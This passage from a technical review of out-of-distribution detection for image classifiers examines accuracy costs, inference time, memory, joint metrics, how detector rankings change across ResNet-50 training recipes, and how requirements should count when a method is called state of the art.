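In the 2021 table, Macêdo and Ludermir mark ACET as having an accuracy drop, but ACET's original experiments don't support this. The test error went from 0.51% to 0.66% on handwritten digits, from 3.53% to 3.52% on house numbers, from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. The largest loss is 0.27 percentage points, well within the limit Macêdo and Ludermir set. Macêdo and colleagues had earlier included ACET in a comparison restricted to methods that showed no accuracy drop in the papers that introduced them.

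The rating probably comes from the reputation of adversarial training, which usually alters ID images and requires the network to give them the same label. This can make classification harder, but the accuracy loss depends on the size of the change. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists accuracies of 75.69% and 75.88% for ResNet-50 networks trained with very small perturbations, close to the 76.18% of OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-50. ACET alters only noise, so it is less likely to interfere with classification. The risk is greater when the outliers are photographs, since some of them show the ID classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such images in their CIFAR-10 outliers even after filtering, and they relax the training on the hardest outliers because it can otherwise lower the network's confidence on real ID images.

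### Adversarial examples used only for tuning

The full Mahalanobis method can also use adversarial examples, but only after training, to fit the regression that combines its layers. This can't change the classifier's accuracy, and the developer does it once per classifier instead of at every training step. Macêdo and colleagues list adversarial training, which ACET needs, separately from adversarial tuning, which Mahalanobis needs. Their later table with Ludermir merges the two into one column for tuning, so it doesn't show the large difference in training time.

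Both uses need a perturbation size. Macêdo and Ludermir note that researchers know suitable values for the standard datasets, but a developer with new data has to find one.

### Why altering the image takes so long

ODIN, Mahalanobis and Generalized ODIN all alter the image before scoring it, which adds a backward pass and a second forward pass. A backward pass is usually slower than a forward one, so the total should be at least three times an ordinary prediction. Macêdo and colleagues timed it for single images on CIFAR-10 classifiers:

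| Network and hardware | Ordinary prediction with MSP (ms) | Altering the image (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, graphics processor | 11.6 | 39.2 | 3.4 |
| ResNet, graphics processor | 4.5 | 15.4 | 3.4 |
| DenseNet, ordinary processor | 18.1 | 242.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNet, ordinary processor | 22.3 | 250.4 | 11.2 |

The estimate of a three- to fourfold slowdown is about right on a graphics processor, but the slowdown is far larger on an ordinary processor, which a cheap device is more likely to have. Macêdo and colleagues assume that energy use rises in proportion to time, but they measured only time. They also give one figure for all three methods, which probably understates the slowdown for the full Mahalanobis method because that method repeats the alteration for several layers.

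Zhang and colleagues timed many more detectors, using a ResNet-50 on batches of 200 ImageNet images. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little time to an ordinary prediction. RotPred, ASH, nearest neighbours and CIDER could take orders of magnitude longer. RotPred and CIDER are training methods, so choosing a training method doesn't guarantee fast detection.

Some of these delays may come from the software. ASH only finds a cutoff among the late features and simplifies them, which takes very little computation compared with running the network. Nearest neighbours was slow here, but its developers found it about as fast as its competitors when they used a fast search library. A timing result therefore applies to one implementation on one machine, and a useful report should include the batch size and hardware.

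### Are all post-hoc methods slow?

Macêdo and Ludermir claim that every known method for already trained classifiers either slows down inference or requires a lot of additional computation. This is true of ODIN, Mahalanobis and Gram matrices, which they discuss, but not of all post-hoc methods.

The maximum logit takes almost no extra computation because, as with the minimum distance score of IsoMax+, the classifier already computes it to choose a class. The energy score adds one exponential per class and a logarithm, which is also negligible next to the billions of operations in a ResNet-50. Even the table by Macêdo and Ludermir has a "no" for the energy-based approach under slow inference.

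These single-pass scores are also a reasonable substitute for ODIN. In OpenOOD, the maximum logit had a higher near-OOD AUROC than ODIN on all four ID datasets. On far-OOD, it was about three points ahead on CIFAR-10, practically level on ImageNet-1K (89.57% against 89.47%) and 0.6 points behind on ImageNet-200. ODIN's additional passes seem to improve detection very little when the developer can't tune it on the test data.

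A developer can avoid slow detectors without retraining anything, so the extra time they take on every input is no reason to prefer a training method.

### Memory

Nearest-neighbour detection needs far more memory on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 late features per image, so storing them for 1.2 million training images takes nearly 10 gigabytes (about 2.5 billion numbers at four bytes each). The network itself takes about 0.1 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features could expose private training data to an attacker.

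They put Mahalanobis in the same resource-intensive group because it also needs the training features. But after set-up it stores only the class averages and the covariance matrix, which for ImageNet total about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes.

Outlier methods need extra memory during training, and Macêdo and Ludermir say that these methods double the memory required. A developer with a small graphics processor can split the batch into parts, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the extra computation.

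### Scoring classification and detection together

AUROC ignores whether the classifier labels an ID image correctly, so a method can raise it while making more mistakes. A risk-coverage curve counts both kinds of failure. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{misclassified ID inputs accepted} + \text{OOD inputs accepted}}{\text{all inputs accepted}}$$

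In the AUROC example, the five ID images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the five OOD images score 0.96, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. Suppose the classifier mislabels the ID image at 0.90. If the system accepts the five highest-scoring images, one is OOD and one is mislabelled, so the risk is 2/5. The average risk over all ten levels of coverage is 0.36. If the classifier mislabels the image at 0.60 instead, the average falls to 0.32, because the system can reject that image earlier. AUROC is 84% in both cases.

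The open-set classification rate curve plots the share of ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The area under this curve is like AUROC, except that a misclassified ID image adds nothing to it. In the example, the image at 0.90 is mislabelled, so its four correctly ordered pairs don't count and the area is 17/25, or 68%. If the image at 0.60 were mislabelled instead, the area would be 18/25, or 72%.

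Published tables usually don't contain enough information to calculate either measure. Generalized ODIN's accuracy and far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 show only that the area is between 60.1% and 74.5%. For MSP on the ordinary classifier, the range is 55.0% to 77.3%. Which method is better depends on whether the misclassified images are also the ones whose scores suggest they are out-of-distribution, so researchers would have to compute the measure from the individual scores.

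The risk-coverage curve also depends heavily on the mixture of test images. With 1% OOD inputs, an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier that accepts everything has a risk of 23.5%. Generalized ODIN's less accurate classifier has a risk of 25.5% even if it rejects every OOD input and no others. With 50% OOD inputs, the ordinary classifier's risk rises to 61.4%, while Generalized ODIN's stays at 25.5%. OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test is close to an even mixture, with 45,000 ID images and 49,000 OOD images in SSB-hard alone. Anyone who reports a joint score should therefore choose an OOD share that is plausible for the application, and give accepted OOD inputs more weight if they do more harm than ordinary mistakes.

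## Does a detector keep its rank on a different classifier?

Researchers usually test post-hoc detectors for ImageNet on a single ResNet-50 with ordinary training. A different detector may work best on a network trained with a different recipe. Any comparison of detectors therefore depends on the classifier they run on, called the base.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how much the underlying classifier matters. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes.

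### A ranking that flips

Four of these networks show the problem clearly. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. TorchVision 2 is a modern training recipe that combines both with label smoothing and other techniques. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better) with iNaturalist's plants as the OOD images.

| Training recipe | ID accuracy (%) | Maximum logit, FPR95 (%) | ReAct, FPR95 (%) |
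|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

The top and bottom rows form a two-by-two comparison. On the ordinary network, ReAct's FPR95, the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts, is 13.87 points lower than the maximum logit's. The same advantage on the TorchVision 2 network, where the maximum logit's FPR95 is 77.52%, would give ReAct 63.65%. ReAct's actual FPR95 there is 88.55%, which is worse than the maximum logit's. The effect of changing the detector therefore depends on the network, which statisticians call an interaction.

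Krumpl and colleagues retuned each detector for each network, so outdated settings don't explain the reversal. They think the cause is in the features. ReAct limits large features, which helps on an ordinary network because OOD images produce more erratic features than ID images do. The newer recipes shrink the features and push many of them close to zero, which makes this difference fade.

Part of ReAct's loss may come from the energy score it uses. The loosest limit in the search affects only the largest 1% of features, so the search could have kept ReAct close to the plain energy score if that had worked better on the validation images.

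### How much the pairing matters

The full experiment used eight OOD test sets in four groups. Near-OOD and far-OOD were the same as in OpenOOD. An "extreme" group contained handwritten digits and small clothing pictures, and a "synthetic" group contained artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources:

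| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD group | 34.22 |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Interaction of detector and OOD group | 5.30 |
| Interaction of network and OOD group | 3.39 |
| Remainder | 10.62 |

The largest share doesn't help in choosing a detector, because it only reflects that some images are harder for detectors in general. The network's own share doesn't help either, because it raises or lowers all the detectors together. The detector's 7.08% is the part of its performance that carries over to every network and group, and the interaction between detector and network is three times as large.

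A small interaction between detector and classifier can change a ranking. In the two-by-two comparison, the interaction reversed the order of the detectors, though it accounts for only about 4% of the variation among the four figures. Its share is that small because both detectors did much worse on the TorchVision 2 network.

With 1,176 pairs of network and detector, some interaction would appear by chance. If the only irregularities were those between test sets in the same group, the interaction of network and detector would get a share of about 2.5%, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. The actual share is far higher, at 21.05%. The interaction of all three would get about 7.5%, so most of its 8.66% could be noise.

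Each recipe has only one network, so the interaction also includes random variation between training runs. That variation is probably a small part of the interaction. Across three networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-200, the standard deviation was below one point for both ReAct and ASH.

The size of the interaction also depends on the test images. Without the near-OOD group, on which most detectors do poorly, its share rises to about a third. Without the far-OOD group, it falls to 16.5%.

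### Better classifiers, worse detection

Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers were also better at OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that this held only up to the accuracy of the ordinary network. The network with the strongest adversarial training had an accuracy of 54.55% and an average AUROC of 70.62% across all detectors and test sets. With AugMix, the figures were 77.63% and 89.72%. TorchVision 2 had the highest accuracy, 80.92%, but an average AUROC of only 74.33%.

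AUROC's rise with accuracy among the less accurate networks is clearer than its fall among the more accurate ones. For networks up to the ordinary network's accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For networks above that accuracy, it is −0.08, which is barely a trend. Most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training, so the rise may reflect the strength of that training rather than accuracy.

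Accuracy is a particularly poor guide to AUROC among the best classifiers. Two recipes from timm, a library of image models, produced networks with accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15% but average AUROCs of 84.65% and 75.69%.

Classification mistakes affect some detectors much more than others. Averaged over the 56 networks, MSP had an AUROC of 90.72% with correctly classified ID images but 67.70% with misclassified ones. For Gram matrices, the figures were 89.67% and 89.66%. But Gram matrices couldn't separate correct classifications from incorrect ones. They scored 50.03% on that task, which is chance, while MSP scored 84.75%. A developer who wants to catch both misclassified and unfamiliar images might need both scores.

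### Specialists and steadier methods

Krumpl and colleagues describe ReAct and SCALE as specialists. SCALE is related to ASH, but multiplies all of an image's features by one factor instead of removing some of them. ReAct and SCALE both do very well on the ordinary network, but their results vary widely on the others, probably because their designers developed them on ordinary networks.

Gram matrices and fDBD, which measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes, are steadier. The average AUROC of Gram matrices was only 1.74 points lower on the other classifiers than on the ordinary network, and that of fDBD was only 2.17 points lower.

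A steadier method isn't necessarily the better choice. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, compared with 6.54 for Gram matrices, though their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. SCALE is a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the network, but it could fail badly on a particular training recipe. For networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, Gram matrices and relative Mahalanobis.

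The result for Gram matrices is surprising because they were among the weakest methods in OpenOOD, where Zhang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 61.70% for near-OOD and 79.71% for far-OOD on an ordinary ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method more closely and uses several layers of the network. They also added the extreme and synthetic images, on which Gram matrices were notably robust. It isn't clear how much each change contributed, but a detector's rank evidently depends on its code and test images as well as its base classifier.

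### Detectors on top of data augmentation

Data augmentation changes the base classifier without changing the loss. On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, AugMix raised MSP's AUROC by 1.47 points, from 76.02% to 77.49%, and ASH's by 3.99 points, from 78.17% to 82.16%. The ASH result was the best near-OOD result in the benchmark at the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation and post-hoc detectors complement each other.

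Their full results are less consistent. The table shows how many points each augmentation added to or took from the AUROC on ImageNet-1K.

| Augmentation | MSP, near | ASH, near | MSP, far | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | −0.24 | +0.04 | +0.50 | −0.84 |
| RandAugment | +0.58 | +1.64 | +0.04 | −0.73 |
| AugMix | +1.47 | +3.99 | +1.44 | +0.31 |
| DeepAugment | +0.65 | +0.97 | +1.03 | −1.84 |
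| PixMix | +0.84 | +0.75 | +0.40 | −3.57 |
| RegMixup | +1.02 | +0.28 | +1.08 | −0.39 |

On near-OOD, ASH gained more than MSP from four of the six augmentations. On far-OOD, all six helped MSP, but five made ASH worse. ASH had little room to improve from its starting 95.74%, but that can't explain a fall of 3.57 points. Each figure comes from one trained network, so the smallest changes may be noise.

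The conflict is even clearer on ImageNet-200, where the figures are averages over three networks. RegMixup, which is based on MixUp, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. Whether RegMixup appears to help therefore depends on which detector it is tested with.

### Transformers

All 56 networks are ResNet-50s. Krumpl and colleagues used a single architecture to isolate the effect of differences in training, so their percentages apply only to ResNet-50. In a small additional test with four vision transformers, methods based on distances or feature statistics again held up fairly well, while those that reshape features got much worse.

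Zhang and colleagues found the same on ImageNet-1K. ASH and ReAct were the two best detectors on a ResNet-50 but lost their lead on two kinds of transformer, while relative Mahalanobis did much better on transformers than on the ResNet. The transformers were about five points more accurate but overall no better at OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have tailored most post-hoc methods to networks like ResNet. The classifiers they downloaded also differ in training recipe, so architecture may not be the only cause.

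*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on smaller datasets. On VGG-13, a convolutional network that predates ResNet, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near-OOD images, but scores based on distances and directions in the feature space became the best as the images grew less similar to the ID data. On vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct an image's features. Only the transformers were pretrained, so this comparison also changes two things at once, the architecture and the pretraining.

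They then tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier without using any OOD images for that classifier. Their predictor uses eight measurements of the trained network, such as how well each class's average features line up with the final layer's weights. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and then used it to shortlist detectors for each ResNet-18.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier graded each shortlist by how far its best detector fell short of the best of all 22 on a risk-coverage measure. The average shortfall was 0.93 on near-OOD and 0.50 on far-OOD, compared with 2.08 and 2.57 for the best policy of always using the same detector. But the shortlists contained about eight detectors, and a developer without OOD images couldn't tell which of them was best. Random shortlists of the same length had shortfalls of 1.46 and 1.43, so part of the improvement came from taking the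 best of about eight detectors. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the transformers, the predictor's shortlists were about as good as random ones. The predictor can't yet replace testing a detector on the network that will use it.

### Four ways to train the same network

Changing the training loss alters the base classifier more directly than augmentation does. Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four losses, running each five times on OpenOOD's data splits. They chose the training settings by classification accuracy on ID validation images.

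Besides cross-entropy, they tested three losses:

- Triplet loss compares an image with one of the same class and one of a different class. If the squared distances between their features are D₊ and D₋, the loss is max(0, D₊ − D₋ + 1), which is zero once the image from the other class is farther away by at least 1.
- Prototype loss learns a point for each class, as IsoMax does, and pulls images towards the point for their class.
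- Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images for that class.

The detection score differs too. Triplet loss uses the distance to the nearest training image, and the other three use MSP or entropy. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
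| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |

Triplet and average precision loss were slightly better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy was the most consistent overall. Triplet loss did badly with more classes. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.12%, compared with 86.66% for cross-entropy, so a researcher who tested it only on CIFAR-10 would have greatly overrated it.

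Prototype loss resembles IsoMax, but unlike IsoMax, it uses squared distances and keeps the same scale in training and detection, so we can infer little about IsoMax from its results.

Genç and colleagues note that they can't attribute a result to the loss alone because they compare pairs of a loss and a score. They also leave out stronger post-hoc scores, which could matter more than the choice of loss. In the OpenOOD results from Zhang and colleagues, nearest neighbours on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 90.64% on near-OOD and 92.96% on far-OOD, higher than any of the four pairs Genç and colleagues tested. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the two papers' cross-entropy baselines differ by less than half a point on these tests.

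### Do the gains add up or cancel?

Combining a training method with a post-hoc detector can raise AUROC by more than the sum of their separate gains. On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, compared with an ordinary classifier using MSP, AugMix alone adds 1.47 points and ASH alone adds 2.15, for a sum of 3.62. Together they add 6.14, so each makes the other more effective.

RegMixup and ASH do the opposite on ImageNet-200 near-OOD. RegMixup alone raises the score by 0.79 points and ASH alone lowers it by 0.96. Adding these effects would give a loss of 0.17 points, but using both methods together lowers the score by 3.96.

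Checking whether separate gains add up is a poor test when AUROC is already high, because AUROC cannot exceed 100%. In the IsoMax group's results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, softmax had an AUROC of 77.4%. Adding ODIN raised it by 15.1 points, and switching to IsoMax raised it by 14.5. Adding both gains to the softmax result would give 107%.

Comparing the remaining errors makes more sense here, where an error is a pair of ID and OOD images ranked in the wrong order. Softmax ranks 22.6% of pairs wrongly, while ODIN reduces this to 7.5% and IsoMax to 8.1%, so each method removes about two thirds of the errors. If each still did so when combined with the other, the error rate would fall to 7.5 × 8.1 / 22.6, or 2.7%. IsoMax with ODIN actually reached 3.1%, so the two methods hardly interfered with each other. They interfered more on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where the error rate was 1.6%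 instead of the expected 0.6%.

*HALO* presents a training method that uses adversarial examples and tests it with many post-hoc scores. ODIN, energy and generalised entropy all improved on the baseline score. But relative Mahalanobis and SHE, a score that compares features with stored class patterns, were less effective than researchers had reported for ordinary networks. The paper suggests that adversarial training may change the internal structure that these scores depend on.

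Evidence on combining post-hoc methods is also mixed. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that scores generally improve when combined with a limit on large features, and that several scores together do better than one. Li and colleagues found that adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped some networks detect textures, but such combinations didn't consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis alone.

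A combination that learns from OOD examples can also look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) divides the gain from such combinations into a part that remains when the OOD dataset changes and a part that doesn't. The split depended much more on what was combined than on the number of parameters, so a combination with few parameters can still learn to recognise one dataset.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the gains from a training method and a detector add up or cancel. Augmentation, for example, doesn't always help ASH. AugMix improves it on near-OOD images, but PixMix makes it worse on far-OOD images.

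### Testing a turnkey loss as a base

A turnkey loss is both a complete detector and a new base for other detectors. Testing the loss alone is enough for a developer who wants nothing extra, but not for one who would also use a post-hoc score. Many such scores need almost no extra computation, so the second kind of developer is probably common.

LogitNorm, the training method from Wei and colleagues, reached an AUROC of 91.54% on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, compared with 85.23% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. But ASH reached 95.74% without retraining the ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues don't report LogitNorm with ASH, so their table doesn't show whether LogitNorm would raise or lower ASH's AUROC.

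A better test would be to train the same network with the ordinary loss and with the new one, then run the same post-hoc scores on both. If energy or nearest neighbours on the ordinary network matches the new loss alone, a developer who can use that score has little reason to retrain. If the new loss also does better when both networks use the same strong score, it produces a better base network. The test should include scores that use the features and scores that use only the logits, since the base network affects them differently. Researchers should pick the best score for each network on separate validation images.

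IsoMax's developers tested it with ODIN and Outlier Exposure, but their main comparisons leave out energy, nearest neighbours, ReAct and ASH. Some detectors also can't work in the usual way on a new loss. SCALE, which had the best average rank in the ResNet-50 study, multiplies all the features by one factor. This would change nothing on IsoMax+, which scales every feature vector to length 1 before it measures distances.

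The training recipe should vary too, because a new loss may not work well with the rest of a modern recipe. TorchVision 2, for example, includes label smoothing, which made IsoMax much worse in its developers' own test. A developer who adds IsoMax to such a recipe without turning off label smoothing could get a worse detector than the original experiments suggest.

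## How should requirements count when a method is called state of the art?

Researchers who call a detector state of the art mean that no known detector does better. To support this claim, they have to decide which detectors to compare it with, including whether to count one that needs 50,000 outlier images or four times the computation. There are at least five reasonable rules for deciding, and applying them to the same results can produce different winners.

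### Five rules

One rule is to compare only detectors with the same requirements. Macêdo and colleagues follow it when they claim state-of-the-art detection for IsoMax "under these severe restrictions". The rule suits a developer who can't meet some requirement at all, since someone with no outlier images learns little from the score of a detector trained on them. But somebody has to decide which detectors have similar enough requirements to be compared, and a small change in that decision can change which detector ranks first.

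Another rule is to put every detector in one list and disclose what each one needs, so that readers can apply their own limits. However, the method at the top of the list gets most of the attention, and ten columns of requirements are hard to weigh by eye. The information is also often missing. Zhang and colleagues know of very little work on OOD detection that considers time or memory.

Researchers can also give both methods the same add-on and measure the difference that remains. If IsoMax beat softmax only when neither had outlier data, a developer with outlier data wouldn't need IsoMax. The table shows this comparison for the IsoMax group's own add-on results. Each figure is IsoMax's AUROC minus softmax's, in points, averaged over three OOD sets.

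| Classifier | No add-on | Both with ODIN | Both with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 14.5 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

IsoMax beats softmax in every comparison, so its lead isn't due only to softmax lacking add-ons. But the lead almost disappears on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet when either add-on is used, so no single number describes IsoMax's advantage over softmax.

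An add-on can also suit one loss better than another. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure makes IsoMax worse, so a developer would leave it off and compare plain IsoMax with softmax plus Outlier Exposure. On the DenseNet, IsoMax then leads by 11.4 points instead of 9.1. The work also grows quickly, because five optional add-ons give 2⁵ = 32 combinations for each loss.

The Pareto front, an idea from economics, avoids naming a single winner. Write a_i for detector a's result on count i, with higher always better. Detector a beats detector b outright if

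$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

A detector is on the Pareto front if no other detector is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A developer can ignore the others, as long as the criteria cover everything that matters to them. But the front grows with the number of criteria. If 40 detectors were ranked randomly and independently on each criterion, the front would contain on average about 4 of them with two criteria, 10 with three and 24 with five. Being on the front is therefore a weak distinction when a comparison uses many criteria.

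The last rule is to assign each requirement a penalty for a particular use and compare the detectors' totals. For example, a team might decide that one missed OOD input is as bad as ten classification errors, and that collecting outliers would take two weeks of work. This is the only rule that leads to a decision, but it can't support a general claim because a team with different penalties might choose a different detector.

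### The rules on CIFAR-10

OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 near-OOD test shows how far the rules can disagree. The AUROCs and accuracies, in percent, come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Accuracy | Outlier data | Retraining | Slow detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 | 94.63 | yes | yes | no |
| RotPred | 92.68 | 95.35 | no | yes | yes |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 95.06 | no | no | yes |
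| MSP | 88.03 | 95.06 | no | no | no |

The speed ratings rely on timings from ImageNet, because Zhang and colleagues didn't time the detectors on CIFAR.

In a single list that discloses each method's requirements, Outlier Exposure is state of the art, and the reader can see that it needs outlier data and retraining. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gaps between the rows (2.6 points for slower detection, 2.0 for retraining and 2.1 for outlier data) don't isolate the value of each requirement. For example, MCD also trains on outliers, but its AUROC of 91.03% is lower than RotPred's.

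Comparing within classes gives four winners. Outlier Exposure leads if anything is allowed, RotPred leads without outlier data, nearest neighbours leads without retraining, and MSP is the choice for a developer who wants nothing extra. If we also rule out slow detection, LogitNorm (92.33%) leads without outlier data, and Relative Mahalanobis (89.80%), which Zhang and colleagues don't name among the slow methods, leads without retraining. Six methods can therefore be called the best on one dataset, depending on the requirements. RotPred's lead is also uncertain, because it is only 0.35 points ahead of LogitNorm and its standard deviation over three runs is 0.27.

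All four methods in the table are on the Pareto front, so this rule doesn't help a developer choose among them. It is more useful for ruling methods out. Comparison with MSP alone rules out 15 of the other 19 post-hoc methods, including energy, ODIN, ReAct and ASH, because they have a lower AUROC on this test, the same accuracy and no fewer requirements.

Small differences can also decide which methods are on the front. If we added a row for MCD, it would join the front because its classifier is 0.32 points more accurate than Outlier Exposure's, which is little more than one standard deviation. This would happen even though MCD has the same requirements as Outlier Exposure and its AUROC is 3.8 points lower. Adding Relative Mahalanobis, by contrast, would remove MSP from the front unless the table also had a column for access to the network's features.

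To estimate how much the outlier data helps, suppose a system receives 100,000 images, 1% of them OOD, and a person checks every image the detector flags. *RankOOD* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, reprints OpenOOD's figures for the share of ID images that each detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. The share is 19.84% for Outlier Exposure, 34.01% for nearest neighbours and 48.17% for MSP.

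Outlier Exposure therefore causes about 19,600 false alarms and nearest neighbours about 33,700, so Outlier Exposure requires about 14,000 fewer checks. It also lowers accuracy by 0.43 points, which adds about 430 classification errors. Leaving aside the work of collecting outliers, Outlier Exposure is the better choice if avoiding one classification error is worth less than avoiding about 33 checks. At ten seconds per check, it saves about 39 hours of checking. A team that can download suitable outliers in an afternoon should probably use them, but a team that would need months to collect them has to process far more images before the effort is worthwhile.

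### Larger and newer tests

CIFAR-10 is a small and old dataset, and Zhang and colleagues submitted these results to a journal in October 2023. The order of the four methods doesn't hold across the rest of their benchmark. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, nearest neighbours scores 80.18% and RotPred 76.43%, both below MSP's 80.27%. Both also score below MSP on ImageNet-200. On these two datasets, MSP matches or beats the other two on every count, so only MSP and Outlier Exposure stay on the front. On ImageNet-1K, RotPred is slightly ahead of MSP again, but nearest neighbours is almost five points behind.

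The more recent *RankOOD* trains a network to put all the classes in a consistent order for each predicted class, on the theory that OOD images are less likely to follow that order. Its near-OOD table compares it with more than 30 other methods, using OpenOOD's published figures for most of them. Outlier Exposure is still first on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200 (labelled Tiny ImageNet in the table), RankOOD, which uses no outlier images, has an AUROC of 85.30%, compared with 84.84% for Outlier Exposure.

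The RankOOD paper claims the best near-OOD performance "among methods that do not rely on outliers". This is true of the average over three ID datasets, where RankOOD scores 85.39% and the runner-up, CRAFT, scores 85.22%. RotPred is missing from the table, but its average in OpenOOD is 83.57%, so including it wouldn't have changed the result. On CIFAR-10, RankOOD scores 90.21%, below LogitNorm, CRAFT and even nearest neighbours, which needs no retraining. A fair summary of the claim would therefore have to mention the averaging.

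### How a class can produce an empty title

If researchers turned the ten items of the earlier checklist into yes-or-no limits, they could define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, but OpenOOD v1.5 supports only 40 methods. Almost any detector could therefore lead some class, and many classes would contain only one.

Researchers can end up with such a narrow class without bad intentions. Macêdo and Ludermir write that they are only interested in comparing methods with efficient inference and no loss of accuracy, and that, to their knowledge, ordinary softmax training and the variants of IsoMax are the only seamless training methods available. First place in that class means only that IsoMax+ beats the ordinary loss and the group's own earlier version. That is worth knowing, but "state of the art" suggests a comparison with more methods. The group's comparisons with Mahalanobis and Outlier Exposure are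 better evidence that its method is good, even though the group calls them unfair.

A class of methods is more convincing if it is defined by something a developer can't do, such as retrain a purchased network, and if someone other than the winner defined it. It should also contain several serious methods from different groups. *RankOOD* does well here because it keeps OpenOOD's division of methods into post-hoc, training without outliers and training with outliers. Zhang and colleagues add a column for accuracy to their main results table, but the table omits tuning, speed and training time.

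LogitNorm and RankOOD both train without outliers, but their training times differ widely. Based on the times per pass in *RankOOD*, LogitNorm takes about 58 hours of computation for its roughly 200 passes over ImageNet-200, while RankOOD takes 117 to 195 hours for its 300 to 500 passes. OpenOOD trained its ordinary classifiers for 100 passes. Some of RankOOD's advantage over these baselines might come from longer training, which the label "without outliers" doesn't record.

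Results should also be labelled with how the method was tuned. Fregonara and colleagues cite work by Koleiev and colleagues (2026), in which a single model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties. They argue that researchers who tune on test data should report it, so that others can compare their results with those of methods tuned the same way.

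### How MLPerf, RobustBench and machine translation handled it

MLPerf is a family of speed tests for AI hardware and software, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It separates entries into divisions and discloses what each entry used. The Closed division is for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, entrants in this division must use the same model as the reference version, while the Open division allows a different model or retraining. The results table lists the software and the type and number of processors, and links to the code.

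MLPerf's divisions made direct comparisons possible, but the results were still hard to interpret. The first inference round had 182 Closed results and 429 Open ones, and HPCwire's *MLPerf Releases First Inference Benchmark Results; Nvidia Touts its Showing* (2019) warned that finding meaningful results would take some work. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022) found that the results had become harder to interpret in some ways because there were more different systems. MLPerf had also just added another division.

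Companies can also choose which divisions and tests to enter. AIwire (2021) covered a round in which, by Nvidia's account, only Nvidia ran all eight Closed tests, Google didn't enter the Closed division, and Intel's Habana ran two tests. First place in a class means less when strong rivals don't enter it. For OOD detection, this is a reason for benchmark maintainers to run the well-known methods themselves, as OpenOOD does.

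MLPerf's most useful idea for researchers may be its rules on wording. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares an Open result with a Closed one to identify every way in which the Open result would fail to qualify as Closed, and to state differences in version, division and chip count. An offender has three business days to take down the claim, and MLCommons can bar repeat offenders or permanently mark their results as non-compliant. OOD research has no body with this authority, but a journal reviewer could ask for the same disclosures.

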